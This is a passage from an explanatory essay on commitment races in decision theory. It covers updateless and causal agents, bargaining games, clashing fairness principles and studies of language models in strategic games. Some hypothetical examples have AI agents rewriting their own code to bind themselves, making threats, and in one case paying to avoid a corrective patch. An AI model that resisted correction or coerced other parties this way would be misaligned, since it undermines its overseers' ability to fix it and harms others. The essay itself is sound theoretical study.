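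Dai doubted that an agent can always choose to use less computing power. Suppose Bob can simulate Alice but decides not to, hoping to move first. If Alice reasons as he does, she may make the same decision, and if both then demand 9, both get nothing. If she is too weak to simulate him, she can't check that he is holding back, and may not trust him. An agent that lacks computing power has neither problem. As long as the other side knows about its weakness, the weaker agent seems to get the advantage of moving first without doing anything.

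Dai therefore asked why timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory and a forerunner of functional decision theory, should lead to "stupid winners". He would have been relieved to find an explanation that made this seem reasonable. But he also wondered whether he was making the same mistake as someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and then asks why the seemingly stupid people who take one box keep winning.

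Yudkowsky replied that nobody had shown that timeless decision theory has this result. A central intuition behind the theory was that "increased computing power, knowledge, or self-control, should not harm a rational agent". Computing power also seemed irrelevant to him, because in simple problems the theory's core reasoning needs very little of it, even for one agent to simulate the other simulating it. An agent too weak for that can't use the theory at all. Agents who can use it don't need to compete at being stupid, and since both want to go first, there is strong reason to think that neither will. Even if Bob foresees a threat, he can choose not to respond to it.

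Yudkowsky allowed for one kind of exception. Evolved minds might manage to go first through crazy reasoning, like a driver who throws out the steering wheel without caring what the other driver has already decided. Dai suggested that a lack of computing power might count as craziness. Yudkowsky rejected this because he meant something much crazier, such as an agent that sees that a conclusion doesn't follow and believes it anyway.

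The argument that Bob can always use less computing power would hold if he were alone, but in a game with Alice he can lose points because of what she believes about his power, whether or not he uses it. The human in Soares and Fallenstein's game writes 9 because the agent has a reputation as a predictor. If the agent quietly stopped predicting and wrote 5, the human would still write 9. Bob needs Alice to expect that he won't give way, which has little to do with how much computing he does. Yudkowsky's principle is therefore best read as a requirement that a good decision theory should meet. Soares's reply to the commenter indicates that researchers who shared the aim still had no algorithm that met it.

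### When it is better to be later

Yudkowsky had asked for examples in which going second is an advantage, and another commenter offered two. In war, a general has an advantage if he knows what the enemy will do and the enemy doesn't know his plans. "Going second" here refers to logical order, not order in time. An army may gain a great deal by reaching a hill first, and may do so because its general predicted the enemy's route.

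The commenter's other example was haggling when neither side is sure of the market price. Suppose a seller thinks a violin is worth about $2,000, while the buyer has reason to think it is worth $5,000. If the seller names a price first, the buyer may get the violin for half its value. If the buyer opens with $4,000, the seller learns that their estimate was much too low. Whoever speaks second has both estimates, so each may prefer to wait. The commenter thought that in practice the side that knows more or has more at stake often goes first, and that this is usually the seller.

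Dai added rock-paper-scissors as a counterexample to the claim that going first is always better. Yudkowsky answered that a player could still go first in that game by fixing a conditional strategy, such as playing rock if the other plays scissors. But the player must know what the other will throw to carry out this strategy, which makes them later by Dai's criterion of who can simulate whom. Counting a conditional strategy as a first move therefore preserves the claim only by changing the meaning of "first".

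More generally, suppose two actions are best responses to each other, as 5 and 5 are in the ten-point game. If Alice decides first, she can commit to her action in the pair, and Bob will respond with his as long as it is his only best response. Deciding first therefore lets Alice get at least as much as she would from whichever such pair is best for her.

In the ten-point game, there are many such pairs, from 9 and 1 to 1 and 9, and Alice and Bob rank them in opposite orders. Going first is valuable there because it lets an agent choose. Chicken has two pairs, one for each driver who might swerve. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one, in which both defect, so Alice gains nothing by fixing a plain action first, since Bob will defect whichever one she fixes on. (A rule that contains a condition, like FairBot's, can do better.)

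Rock-paper-scissors has no such pair, because every throw loses to another. A player does best by being unpredictable, for instance by rolling a die that the other side can't simulate. Rolling that die in the ten-point game would remove Alice's leverage, because demanding 9 helps her only if Bob can predict it.

The rule assumes that both sides know the payoffs, which isn't true in the violin example. When an agent's move reveals something it knows about the stakes, the agent can lose more by going first than it gains by choosing the pair.

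### Programs that can rewrite themselves

Alice's leverage depends on her demand staying fixed, and it isn't obvious that a computer program can guarantee this. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems will be able to commit much more easily than humans. People can swear oaths and later break them, usually damaging their reputation, whereas a program can commit by altering its own code. Kokotajlo also expects these commitments to be more credible, especially in acausal bargaining, where the other side is effectively watching the agent think and bluffing is impossible.

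However, a program that can commit itself by editing its own code can often undo the edit later. Suppose Alice is a program and adds a line to her code that reads "demand 9". If another part of her could delete the line, Bob learns little from reading it. He has to work out whether anything would ever lead her to delete it, including her own later thoughts about him. She can make this easier for him by removing her ability to edit herself, but then she also can't fix any mistakes in her code.

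Even complete knowledge of Alice's code may not show whether she is committed. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post imagined a driver who throws out the steering wheel but relies on a friend to jump in at the last minute with a replacement. Alice might similarly have an operator who restores her from a backup when a deal looks likely to fail. Anyone who predicts her behavior without accounting for the operator would wrongly conclude that she is committed.

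Bob may also be looking at an old copy of Alice. Soares and Fallenstein describe a researcher who has a copy of an agent's original code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays the researcher $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the agent would pay. After the researcher has copied the code, but before they decide whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. It would clearly benefit from doing so, because the researcher could predict this change from the original code and would not release the virus.

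An agent that follows causal decision theory doesn't make the change, because it reasons that the researcher's prediction comes from the copy, which its own rewriting can't affect, and that if the virus arrives anyway, paying is cheaper than refusing. The researcher predicts this and collects the money. Soares and Fallenstein find the same pattern when such an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a duplicate of itself. Causal decision theory recommends that the agent rewrite itself to cooperate before the duplication, because the duplicate will inherit the change, but recommends leaving the code alone afterwards.

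For causal agents, the date when the other side obtained its information matters, even though dates are irrelevant to logical order. If Alice is a causal agent and believes that Bob is working from last year's copy of her, she sees no point in binding herself today. To predict her from that copy, Bob has to predict how she has rewritten herself since.

Reading another program's strategy is within the reach of current AI. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could predict which programs would reciprocate cooperation, and varied the task by masking and obfuscating the code. They concluded that the models can reason about strategic code. However, they tested programs that run as written, which are easier to predict than a program that may replace itself.

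### What language models do in games

Several recent studies of language models are relevant to whether such agents could predict each other's demands and would give way to them. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* covers more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in game-theoretic scenarios. Its statistical method uses only 5 to 10 sample scenarios from a model to forecast the model's behaviour in others. The forecasts account for 51% of the variation in that behaviour on average, and 70% at best, so an outsider can partly predict these models without running them. These percentages aren't comparable with the 56% that Alice needs, because a forecast can capture a model's general tendency to cooperate and still miss the number it names in a particular bargain.

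Having a copy of the other agent may not be enough to predict it accurately. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the same language model plays both sides of a game, with a different role for each instance. The two instances coordinate worse than they would if the model had a consistent idea of the natural convention, which would earn them the maximum reward. The models also respond to wording that has no effect on the payoffs. Renaming two actions "red light" and "blue light" made GPT models more likely to choose an action that reveals information to their partner. If Alice were a model like this, Bob could have her code and know every payoff, and still mispredict her because he described the game to her copy in different words from the ones she was given.

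There is some evidence that models would give their best response. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning first, as best-responding agents would. This is weak evidence, though, because in a dilemma like the Prisoner's Dilemma defection is best whatever the other side does. A model could defect there and still turn down 1 point out of 10.

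Training can push a model's stated views in the same direction. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on games against a twin, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns reward. Afterwards, over 1,000 samples, the model was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory the correct theory. An agent that followed this theory would take Alice's 9 as given and ask for 1, but a model may not bargain according to the theory it endorses.

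Other findings make it risky for Alice to assume that a model will give way. The study of 200,000 decisions found that models cooperate with a stranger as much as with a copy of themselves if they infer that the stranger's policy is correlated with their own. It also found that different model families respond in opposite ways to an instruction to be rational. So if all Alice knows about Bob is that his designers told him to be rational, she can't tell how he will respond to a demand for 9.

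*Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) is about agents that influence each other without communicating and whose interests partly conflict. Commenting on other researchers' experiments, Chan notes that some recent models do reason about superrationality, the idea that agents who reason alike should expect to choose alike. This seems to help them avoid defecting against identical copies, but different models need further, possibly quite advanced, abilities to cooperate without communicating. A model that expects others to reason as it does may cooperate and be exploited, and Chan sees some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, was vulnerable in this way. In the ten-point game, such a model might ask for 5 because it expected everyone else to do the same, and get nothing from an opponent that had committed to 9.

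### Bargaining position and raw power

Even if all the conditions hold, an early commitment may not be worth much. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that raw power, including intelligence, will always matter more than a good bargaining position. The argument starts from the premise that if Alice can harm Bob by at most X, she can't push him more than X below the best he could otherwise get, however skilfully she bargains. The researcher with the virus can't extract more than $150 million, because beyond that the agent would rather suffer the damage.

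Alice's skill gains her little if X is small, and if X is large, she is probably strong enough to get most of what she wants without Bob. The commenter argued that threats matter only between agents of similar strength or where destroying is much easier than creating, and thought both situations seemed unlikely. The commenter made an exception for acausal trade between different universes, but doubted that such trade is real.

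Alice and Bob's original trade of resources illustrates this limit. If they consider only deals in which each spends the same number of units on Bob's aims, the best deal for Alice that Bob would still accept gives her 12.5 and leaves him with the 3.16 he would get without a deal. The best deal for Bob gives him about 4.47 and leaves her with her original 10. Their resources determine this range, and going first can move them from one end of it to the other. It can't move them outside the range as long as neither can threaten anything worse than not trading. If Alice could threaten to spend her units on something Bob hates, the range would widen.

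When agents can talk, greater ability seems to bring a larger share. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 negotiation games in which over 30 language models divided items, bargained over treaties or set a shared budget. More capable models increased the total gains and also extracted more from weaker counterparts, the opposite of Dai's stupid winners. But these negotiations ran over several turns, so a strong model could probe and persuade its counterpart, which Bob can't do. We also can't infer from this result how a strong model would fare against a weak one that had visibly fixed its demand.

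Another commenter argued that the real race is for knowledge and understanding, and that more powerful agents will usually win it. Kokotajlo replied with a version of the number game in which an agent that knows almost nothing commits to a plan that benefits it, and to war if anyone refuses. A better-informed agent can foresee this commitment. If that agent is also a coward in Kokotajlo's sense, it goes along with the plan, so its extra knowledge leaves it worse off.

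Kokotajlo accepts that raw power is very useful and perhaps generally more desirable than bargaining power. On Earth, one AI system might become so much stronger than the others that bargaining would hardly matter. But agents who can bind themselves may still do so, and each has some incentive to do it early, while it knows relatively little. The limit on what Alice can win doesn't remove this incentive. Superior force is also less useful between agents who can never reach each other than it is on Earth, since neither can take what the other has.

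## Why updateless agents are drawn to commit before thinking

An agent can make commitments one at a time. Alice might fix her demand in the ten-point game today and resolve tomorrow never to pay blackmailers. If she instead becomes updateless, she settles both questions at once, because her policy covers every situation she might face. To anyone who can predict her, each part of that policy is as binding as a separate commitment.

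In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo treats going updateless as a way of making many commitments at once, and argues that narrow consequentialists have strong incentives to make themselves updateless as soon as they can.

Choosing a policy is much harder than choosing a demand. Suppose Alice will make ten yes-or-no observations and then take one of two actions. Her policy needs an action for each of the 1,024 combinations she could see, so she has 2 to the power of 1,024 policies to choose from, a number with 309 digits. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (Demski, 2019) describes the problem this creates for updateless decision theory, or UDT. An agent that wants others to react to its policy has to settle it early and keep it simple enough to predict, so it has less time to make a more complicated decision.

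### The causal agent's deadline

Even agents that aren't yet updateless have some reason to hurry. Soares and Fallenstein ask what a causal agent would turn itself into if it could rewrite its own code. In their virus example, the agent pays once the virus is out. But if it could rewrite itself before the researcher copies its code, it would become an agent that refuses to pay.

Suppose Alice is a causal agent who rewrites herself on 1 June. If Bob copies her code in July, he gets the new version, which refuses to pay when threatened. Her rewrite causes him to get that version, so she counted this as a benefit when she made the change. But if Bob copied her code in May, the rewrite can't change his copy, so she builds in no resistance to him and pays if he threatens her in December. Soares and Fallenstein find that, in general, when others act on predictions of a rewritten causal agent, it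 does well in situations that began after the change and badly in those that began before it.

Soares and Fallenstein call their own example retro blackmail, because the researcher holds the agent's original code. The agent can't protect itself by rewriting its code, however soon it acts, because the researcher's copy stays the same. It may even resist a patch that would make it refuse to pay. If it is sure that the copy the researcher is studying would leave itself unchanged, it expects the threat to arrive whatever it does, so the patch would raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million. They calculate that the agent would pay $49 million to avoid the patch.

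To fix this, an agent must choose a whole policy in advance and also recognise that the researcher's copy runs the same algorithm, so that if the agent decides to refuse, the copy does too. An agent that compares policies only by what they cause refuses in the ordinary case but still pays in the retro one. With both features, the agent refuses no matter when the researcher took the copy. Dai's theory has both, although Soares and Fallenstein note that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to formalise the second.

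Delay is therefore risky for a causal agent. Each day it waits, others may acquire copies of its old code, and it can never protect itself against them. But when it rewrites itself, it commits to a plan based on what it believes that day, when it may still know little.

### Learning by thinking

An agent that follows Dai's theory has a different deadline, because it can learn things without observing anything. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with the trillionth digit of pi. Suppose that if the digit is even, a predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor gives the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have paid had the digit been even. As with the coin, paying is the better policy before the agent has calculated the digit, but once the agent finds that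 the digit is even, paying looks like a pure loss of $100.

An agent that is updateless only about its observations now refuses to pay, because it calculated the digit rather than observing it. A logically updateless agent pays, because it is also updateless about the results of its own reasoning.

Acausal bargaining depends heavily on this kind of learning. The powerful predictor that gives way to a human's 9 computes the number rather than observing it, so being updateless about observations doesn't help. A commenter on Demski's 2019 post used Chicken to explain the alternative. Even if an agent proves that the other driver won't swerve, perhaps it shouldn't treat that as a fixed fact when choosing its own move.

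Nobody knows how to build an updateless agent in general. As Demski says, "thinking longer is a kind of updating", and an updateless agent tries to avoid updating. An agent that already knew all of mathematics would only have to plan for observations. In principle, it could write a table of responses to them at the start, and its later selves would only have to look up the right row. But a real agent's later selves will know more mathematics than the self that writes the table, so that earlier self must leave instructions for a reasoner it doesn't fully understand. It could add rows for the results of future calculations, but to fill them in sensibly it would have to do more calculations, and the table has no rows for the results of those.

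A later version of Dai's theory, UDT 2, lets the agent decide how long to think before it picks a policy. Demski objects that this works well only if the agent's early beliefs are good enough for it to recognise how bad they are. Logical induction can't ensure this, because its guarantees concern the long run.

### When to fix the policy

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) describes a simpler arrangement. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time, then uses the beliefs it has by then to choose a policy. The policy governs how the agent uses everything the inductor works out later. Demski suggests that the short time could, for example, be the logarithm of the full running time. An agent that could run its inductor for a million days would then choose its policy after about 20 days (using base 2).

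In the game with the digit of pi, this agent learns to pay as long as it can't calculate the digit before it chooses. If it chose earlier, it would also pay on digits that are easier to calculate, but it would have to take crazier possibilities seriously. Demski regards this as a real trade-off.

In another of Demski's examples, someone creates an agent to plant flowers but gives it an arbitrary goal. The creator examines the agent's code and runs it only if it will predictably plant them. Planting flowers is worse for the agent than not planting them, but better than never having existed. If the agent fixes its policy before working out whether it exists, it plants the flowers, so the creator runs it. But it has no reason to adopt that policy if it starts out knowing that it exists.

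The agent should therefore choose after its beliefs have become sensible, but before it learns whatever it ought to be updateless about. Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it offers no principled way to find that moment. One commenter suggested that the agent could watch for problems like counterfactual mugging from the start and decide what to do as soon as it detected one. Demski replied that its first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to detect them. Another commenter warned that an agent that is updateless about too much may hand control to beings its designers don't think exist, while one that is updateless about too little may miss out on cooperating with distant agents who reason as it does.

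An updateless agent's best bargaining policy depends heavily on what it knows about others when it fixes that policy, as Kokotajlo explained in a comment on the 2019 post. If a cowardly agent will simulate the updateless agent at that moment or later and give in to its demands, the best policy is to make demands, so the updateless agent is a bully. But if it already believes that others have committed to demands, the best policy is to give in, so it is also a coward.

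Here is an example, with made-up numbers, of how these pressures combine. Alice passes through four stages of thought and can fix her policy at any of them. A fair deal is worth 5 points to her. The earlier she fixes her policy, the cruder it will be and the more of those points she will lose. But the longer she thinks, the more likely she is to have worked out that Bob has committed to demanding 9. If she has, yielding then looks like her best policy, and it leaves her with 1 point instead of 5.

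| Stage at which Alice fixes her policy | Cost of a poor policy | Chance that she has learned of the demand | Average cost of yielding | Value to Alice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Third | 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |

Alice does best to fix her policy at the second stage. Without the risk of discovering a hard demand, the four stages would be worth 1, 3, 4 and 4.5, and she would continue to the last.

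Agents have more reason to commit early when they expect each other to do so. If Alice's chances of learning of a hard demand were half as large, the third stage would be her best time to commit, worth 2.8. If others instead started committing sooner, and the chances at the last three stages rose to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, none of those stages would be worth more than 0.8. Alice would then fix her policy at the first stage, which is worth 1.

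Alice also has to estimate these chances before she has done the thinking. Suppose that at the first stage she believes the higher figures, when in fact nobody has committed to a hard demand. She fixes her policy immediately and gets 1 point when she could have had 4.5. To discover her mistake in time, she would have to think about what other agents are likely to do, and that is the thinking she expects to cost her. Participants in this debate call such a belief a trapped prior: an early belief that makes learning more look harmful, so that the agent never corrects it. (The phrase can also describe a mind that gives its old beliefs too much weight when it meets new evidence. Alice may weigh evidence perfectly well, but she fixes her policy before she has any.)

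Kokotajlo felt this temptation on first learning about updatelessness, and resolved to be updateless from then on. Kokotajlo was later glad to have had no way to make the resolution binding. When asked why, Kokotajlo suspected that every known version would have led to disastrous behaviour, but couldn't give a clear example.

### Reconstructing an early commitment

Perhaps Alice doesn't need to commit early. One commenter on Kokotajlo's post thought of updateless decision theory as letting an agent "travel back in logical time". The commenter pictured an agent's life as a tree that branches wherever an observation or a decision could have gone differently. Working out the best commitment for every branch in advance would take far too much effort, so the agent can wait to see which branch it is on. It then does what it would have committed to if it had thought about this situation beforehand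 with its present intelligence.

If this works, Alice can go on to the fourth stage, learn that Bob demands 9, and still act on the policy she would have chosen before she knew. She gets the benefit of committing early without having to commit in ignorance.

Kokotajlo replied that the hypothetical is hard to specify. Alice's present intelligence includes much that she has learned, perhaps even how common threats are, and it is unclear how much of this she may keep when she imagines deciding beforehand. If she keeps her knowledge that agents like Bob tend to make hard demands, the imagined Alice plans to give in, and so the real one does too. If she removes too much, the imagined Alice is as ignorant as the real one was at the first stage, and will often make commitments that the real one can now see are foolish. Kokotajlo had heard of several ways to decide what she should keep, and recalled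 that each had failed.

We can't easily imagine an Alice who knows everything about bargaining in general and nothing about Bob, because these kinds of knowledge are hard to separate. Soto points out that thinking about a game's basic incentives can already tell an agent something about the other player's strategy. For example, if Alice works out what any capable bargainer would do in Bob's position, she has learned something about Bob.

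The commenter acknowledged that reconstruction also makes an agent less transparent. Bob can easily predict Alice if she fixed a demand of 5 long ago. If she will instead reconstruct her policy when the time comes, he has to work out how she will do it, and if he can't, her policy doesn't influence him. The commenter thought this loss was generally worth accepting, because being smart makes an agent harder to predict anyway.

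### Choosing what to ignore

Soto considers a more direct solution, which is to learn everything and then decide what to use. Alice would learn Bob's demand along with all the useful mathematics, then ignore the demand. But she needs a procedure for deciding what to ignore. If the procedure depends on everything she has learned, Bob's demand can influence it, and he may be able to exploit that. If it doesn't, she is being updateless, and the procedure is only as good as her beliefs when she chose it. Deciding what to be updateless about therefore raises the original problem again.

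This would matter less if Alice knew what situations she would face. Soto imagines an agent that would need the trillionth digit of pi only if a quiz-show host asked for it. The agent could commit to calculating the digit if asked and then forgetting it, and would still be just as ready to pay the predictor. But agents usually don't know in advance which situations will arise, or which information will matter in them.

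In their work on logical updatelessness, Soto and Demski had some ideas for combining the benefits of learning with those of commitment, but their framework still left open what an agent should update on. Functional decision theory doesn't settle this either. It starts from an agent's beliefs, at a single moment, about how its computations affect others. Soto argues that if those beliefs favour committing without further thought, an agent following the theory can still fall into a commitment race when playing Chicken.

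A commenter on Soto's post suggested that an agent could be updateless about what it observes but update freely on what it computes. Such an agent would still pay the driver who rescues it from the desert, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It wouldn't pay the predictor after calculating the digit of pi, but the commenter doubted that such cases would be common. When they did come up, the agent might be able to compensate, for instance by building another agent that would pay. Demski leans the same way in his 2019 post, but is uncomfortable treating uncertainty about observations and uncertainty about computations so differently.

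Soto had two objections. The first, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, was that there is no sharp distinction between what we learn by observation and what we learn by pure reasoning. Soto was more worried that other agents might not give up the advantages of being updateless about logic. If Bob commits to 9 and Alice updates on her computations, she works out his demand and asks for 1. In bargaining, an agent that follows the proposal may therefore lose much more than the rarity of bets on digits of pi would suggest. The commenter was willing to lose some value to avoid the problems that logical updatelessness creates.

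Agents may still find workable compromises. Soto thinks they might notice that some areas of thought are usually safe to explore, or make partial commitments, as in work on open-minded updatelessness. But an agent has to judge whether an area is safe before exploring it, and agents with different early beliefs may judge differently.

### Whether information can harm an updateless agent

Commenting on Soto's post, Yudkowsky said that updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by information, so he didn't recognise the picture of an updateless agent as terrified of it. An updateless agent responds to each new fact in the way its past self would have wanted, so learning the fact can't set it against its earlier plans. It would have a reason to stay ignorant only if some perverse agent punished it specifically for having learned something. Yudkowsky held that the punisher would have to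 lose by doing this, since no agent should be able to gain from such behaviour.

Updateless agents can use information. Another commenter gave the example of pressing a red button after seeing a red light and a blue button after seeing a blue one, a policy that causal, evidential and updateless agents would all adopt. Alice, too, can fix her policy at the second stage and keep thinking until the fourth. For example, her policy might be to use what she learns about the value of the points, but to ask for 5 no matter what Bob demands. Learning that he demands 9 then doesn't change what she does, although she gets nothing if he won't back down.

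Soto agreed with Yudkowsky's account of updatelessness and said that describing the agent as "scared" had been a caricature. Soto was concerned about how an agent decides which of its future actions should depend on which information. It has to decide this from its early beliefs, and it can be wrong. Alice can keep most of the benefit of later thought if she already knows enough at the second stage to say which discoveries she should use. Otherwise, her policy may stop her from using a discovery that would have helped her, no matter how well she understands it by the fourth stage.

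Their disagreement is therefore mostly about how good early policies are likely to be. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable agents to avoid commitment races, but Soto has found no convincing argument that they will. Soto accepts that superintelligent systems will probably solve many problems that seem impossible to us, but doubts that this applies when a problem gets harder as the agents get smarter. For example, getting better at Go helps an agent beat a human, but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. Bargaining may be similar, since better reasoners can find better ways both to cooperate and to take a little more than their share. Soto thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences will coordinate easily, without falling into commitment races.

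Agents that stake everything on their early beliefs might not last long. Soto compares them to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth. If each bet has a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it, staking everything every time gives the highest average winnings, but the gambler has a 99.4% chance of having nothing left after ten bets. A gambler who stakes only part of their wealth each time tends to survive longer. Similarly, an agent committed to aggression does very well where others give way and very badly where they don't, while one that adapts to others avoids conflict. But others may exploit the adaptable agent until it has lost most of its resources, so Soto leaves open which kind of agent would survive.

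Even if Alice and Bob both choose sensibly from their early beliefs, their policies may be incompatible. Demski compares an updateless agent to someone who chooses rules from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing what position they will occupy. A single agent can coordinate with its later selves this way because they all reason from the same starting beliefs. Alice and Bob may have different starting beliefs, and if both set aside what they have since learned, they lose much of the evidence that would help them guess each other's beliefs.

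## How early commitments become incompatible

Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* starts from narrow consequentialists, who are both bullies and cowards. Concern for reputation can stop them from giving in. For example, such an agent won't hand its lunch money to a schoolyard bully if it expects that to invite much more bullying. But giving in is still the better choice when the stakes are high enough or reputation matters little enough.

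Such agents can end up in a commitment race. Each gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, so all of them commit sooner than is good for them as a group. Their commitments can be incompatible when they commit "at the same time", which Kokotajlo uses to mean in ignorance of each other. Neither decision is then later than the other in logical time, and neither agent has adjusted to what the other has done. They are like two drivers in a game of Chicken who have both thrown out their steering wheels, so that neither can swerve.

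### Commit or wait

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose once between committing to a demand for 9 of the 10 points and waiting. An agent that waits finishes thinking, finds out whether the other has committed, and gives its best response. If neither has committed, they split the points evenly. The payoffs (Alice's first) are:

| | Bob waits | Bob commits to 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alice waits** | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
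| **Alice commits to 9** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let p be the probability that Bob commits. If Alice commits, she gets 9 when he waits and nothing when he commits, for an average of 9(1 − p). If she waits, she gets 5 when he waits and 1 when he commits, for an average of 5 − 4p. Committing is therefore better for her as long as p is below 0.8.

This game has two equilibria in which one agent commits and gets 9 points while the other waits and gets 1. But Alice and Bob can't tell from the game which of them should wait, and they can't discuss it. In the only equilibrium where they both use the same strategy, each commits with probability 0.8. Both then commit 64% of the time and get nothing. Each expects 1.8 points on average, although each would get 5 if both waited.

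Smaller demands would do less damage. If the only commitment on offer were to some other number, the symmetric equilibrium would look like this:

| Demand | Chance that each agent commits | Chance of a clash | Average for each agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 20% | 4% | 4.8 |
| 7 | 40% | 16% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |
| 9 | 80% | 64% | 1.8 |

Alice and Bob would both prefer that nobody could commit to more than 6. But if Alice can choose her own number, she has no reason to stop at 6. If Bob waits, she gets more by committing to 9, and if he has committed to 6 or more, she gets nothing whether she commits to 6 or 9.

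An equilibrium also requires each agent to be right about how often the other commits, and agents that commit early may be badly wrong. If both believe the other commits half the time, each expects 4.5 from committing and 3 from waiting, so both commit and they clash every time. If both believe the other commits 90% of the time, each expects 0.9 from committing and 1.4 from waiting, so both wait and each gets 5.

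Expecting the worst of each other therefore keeps Alice and Bob from clashing here, whereas it made Alice commit sooner in the earlier example with four stages of thought, which left out the risk of a clash. If Alice expects a hard demand from Bob, she has reason to hurry as long as she can still commit first and he will learn of her commitment and adjust to it. If he has already committed, hurrying only ruins the deal. She may have to decide without knowing which situation she is in.

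Identical programs that know they are identical could avoid incompatible commitments, but only if they treat their choices as linked. If one commits with probability p, so does the other, and each expects 5(1 − p²) points, which is highest when neither ever commits. A causal agent takes its copy's choice as given, so it may still race to commit before its copy does.

### A clash without greed

The agents in this game clash because both want almost everything, but in Kokotajlo's main example neither side is trying to exploit anyone. Two AI systems think for a while about game theory and commitment races, and each rewrites itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But one counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, learn about each other, and end up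 in all-out war.

The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative 25 years after Nash's. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain from any deal the other would accept, and makes that fraction as large as possible.

In the ten-point game, both solutions give Alice and Bob 5 each. They can differ when the options are lopsided. Suppose Alice and Bob get 0 each without a deal, and the best available deals lie on a straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 7), with Alice's payoff first. Bob loses only 0.3 points for each point Alice gains, so if she gets x, he can get up to 10 − 0.3x.

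- For the Nash solution, the product x(10 − 0.3x) keeps growing until x is about 16.7, which is past the end of the line. The solution is therefore the endpoint, (10, 7).
- For the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each side could gain at most 10, so equal fractions mean equal amounts. Setting x equal to 10 − 0.3x gives about (7.69, 7.69).

Suppose Alice has committed to accepting no less than her Nash share, 10, and Bob to accepting no less than his Kalai-Smorodinsky share, 7.69. No deal meets both demands, so they get nothing, or less than nothing if they also punish each other. Bob would have received 7 under the Nash deal, only 0.69 less than he demanded.

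If Alice and Bob had adopted each other's principles, they wouldn't have fought. Alice would have asked for 7.69 and Bob for 7, leaving 0.69 that Bob could have had. A mismatch causes a clash only when each agent holds the principle that favours it. Agents that choose their principles before they know their positions may avoid this by luck, but those that already know their positions are tempted to choose the one that favours them.

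Alice and Bob can each defend their principle. Bob might point to an earlier time when the best deals ran from (0, 10) to (7.5, 7.5) and then down to (10, 0). Both solutions would have picked (7.5, 7.5). New options then produced the present line, on which Bob can get at least as much as before for any given payoff to Alice. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises his payoff to 7.69, but the Nash solution cuts it to 7 even though his options improved.

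Alice can reply that moving from his deal to hers raises her payoff by 30% and lowers his by only 9%. She might add that his principle depends on deals nobody would choose. If every deal that gave her more than 7.69 became unavailable, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would give her only 6.25, even though (7.69, 7.69) remained possible.

Much smaller disagreements can do as much harm. In Alice and Bob's original trade, if each spends the same number of units on Bob's aims, that number is about 1.846 under the Nash solution and about 1.848 under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If Alice refuses to go above the first figure and Bob refuses to go below the second, a difference of about 0.002 units puts them back at 10 and 3.16 instead of about 11.3 and 3.8. A little tolerance would prevent this failure, but an agent that knows how much the other tolerates can ask for that much more.

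*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) uses the same pair of solutions to show how cooperation can fail even when everyone's payoffs are completely transparent. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) describes the general problem as disagreement over principles for choosing among deals that benefit everyone. This disagreement is an important obstacle in asymmetric bargaining, though it doesn't arise in purely cooperative games or simple social dilemmas. It is a particular concern for AI agents because their developers may train them independently before they interact.

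Studying more game theory might not lead the agents to the same solution either, since different models of bargaining support different solutions. Models in which the two sides take turns making offers tend to support the Nash solution. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) follows Schelling and models two sides who announce demands and face a penalty for backing down. When the penalty is very large and the bargainers can renegotiate, the result is a third answer, the Kalai solution, which divides the gains in a fixed proportion that depends on how patient the bargainers are and how large a penalty each faces for conceding. Alice and Bob never exchange offers, so they would first have to agree on which model of negotiation to follow.

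### Rational bargainers who fail to agree

Economists had shown decades earlier that rational bargainers can lose a deal by committing to incompatible demands. Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) was the first to analyse Schelling's tactics in a formal game. Two bargainers announce demands simultaneously. If the demands conflict, each privately learns their own penalty for backing down, then decides whether to stick to their demand or accept the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing. In the basic version, backing down carries either no penalty or one greater than the value of the whole prize.

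*Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011) modifies this model slightly so that the two sides split the difference if both back down. In this version, nobody wants to make a modest demand. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of facing too large a penalty to back down, and both are about to demand 5. Alice considers asking for 5.5. An agent that can back down without penalty will do so here, because holding firm would risk the whole deal for very little.

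| Who can't back down | Chance | What Alice gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 81% | 5.25 |
| Only Alice | 9% | 5.5 |
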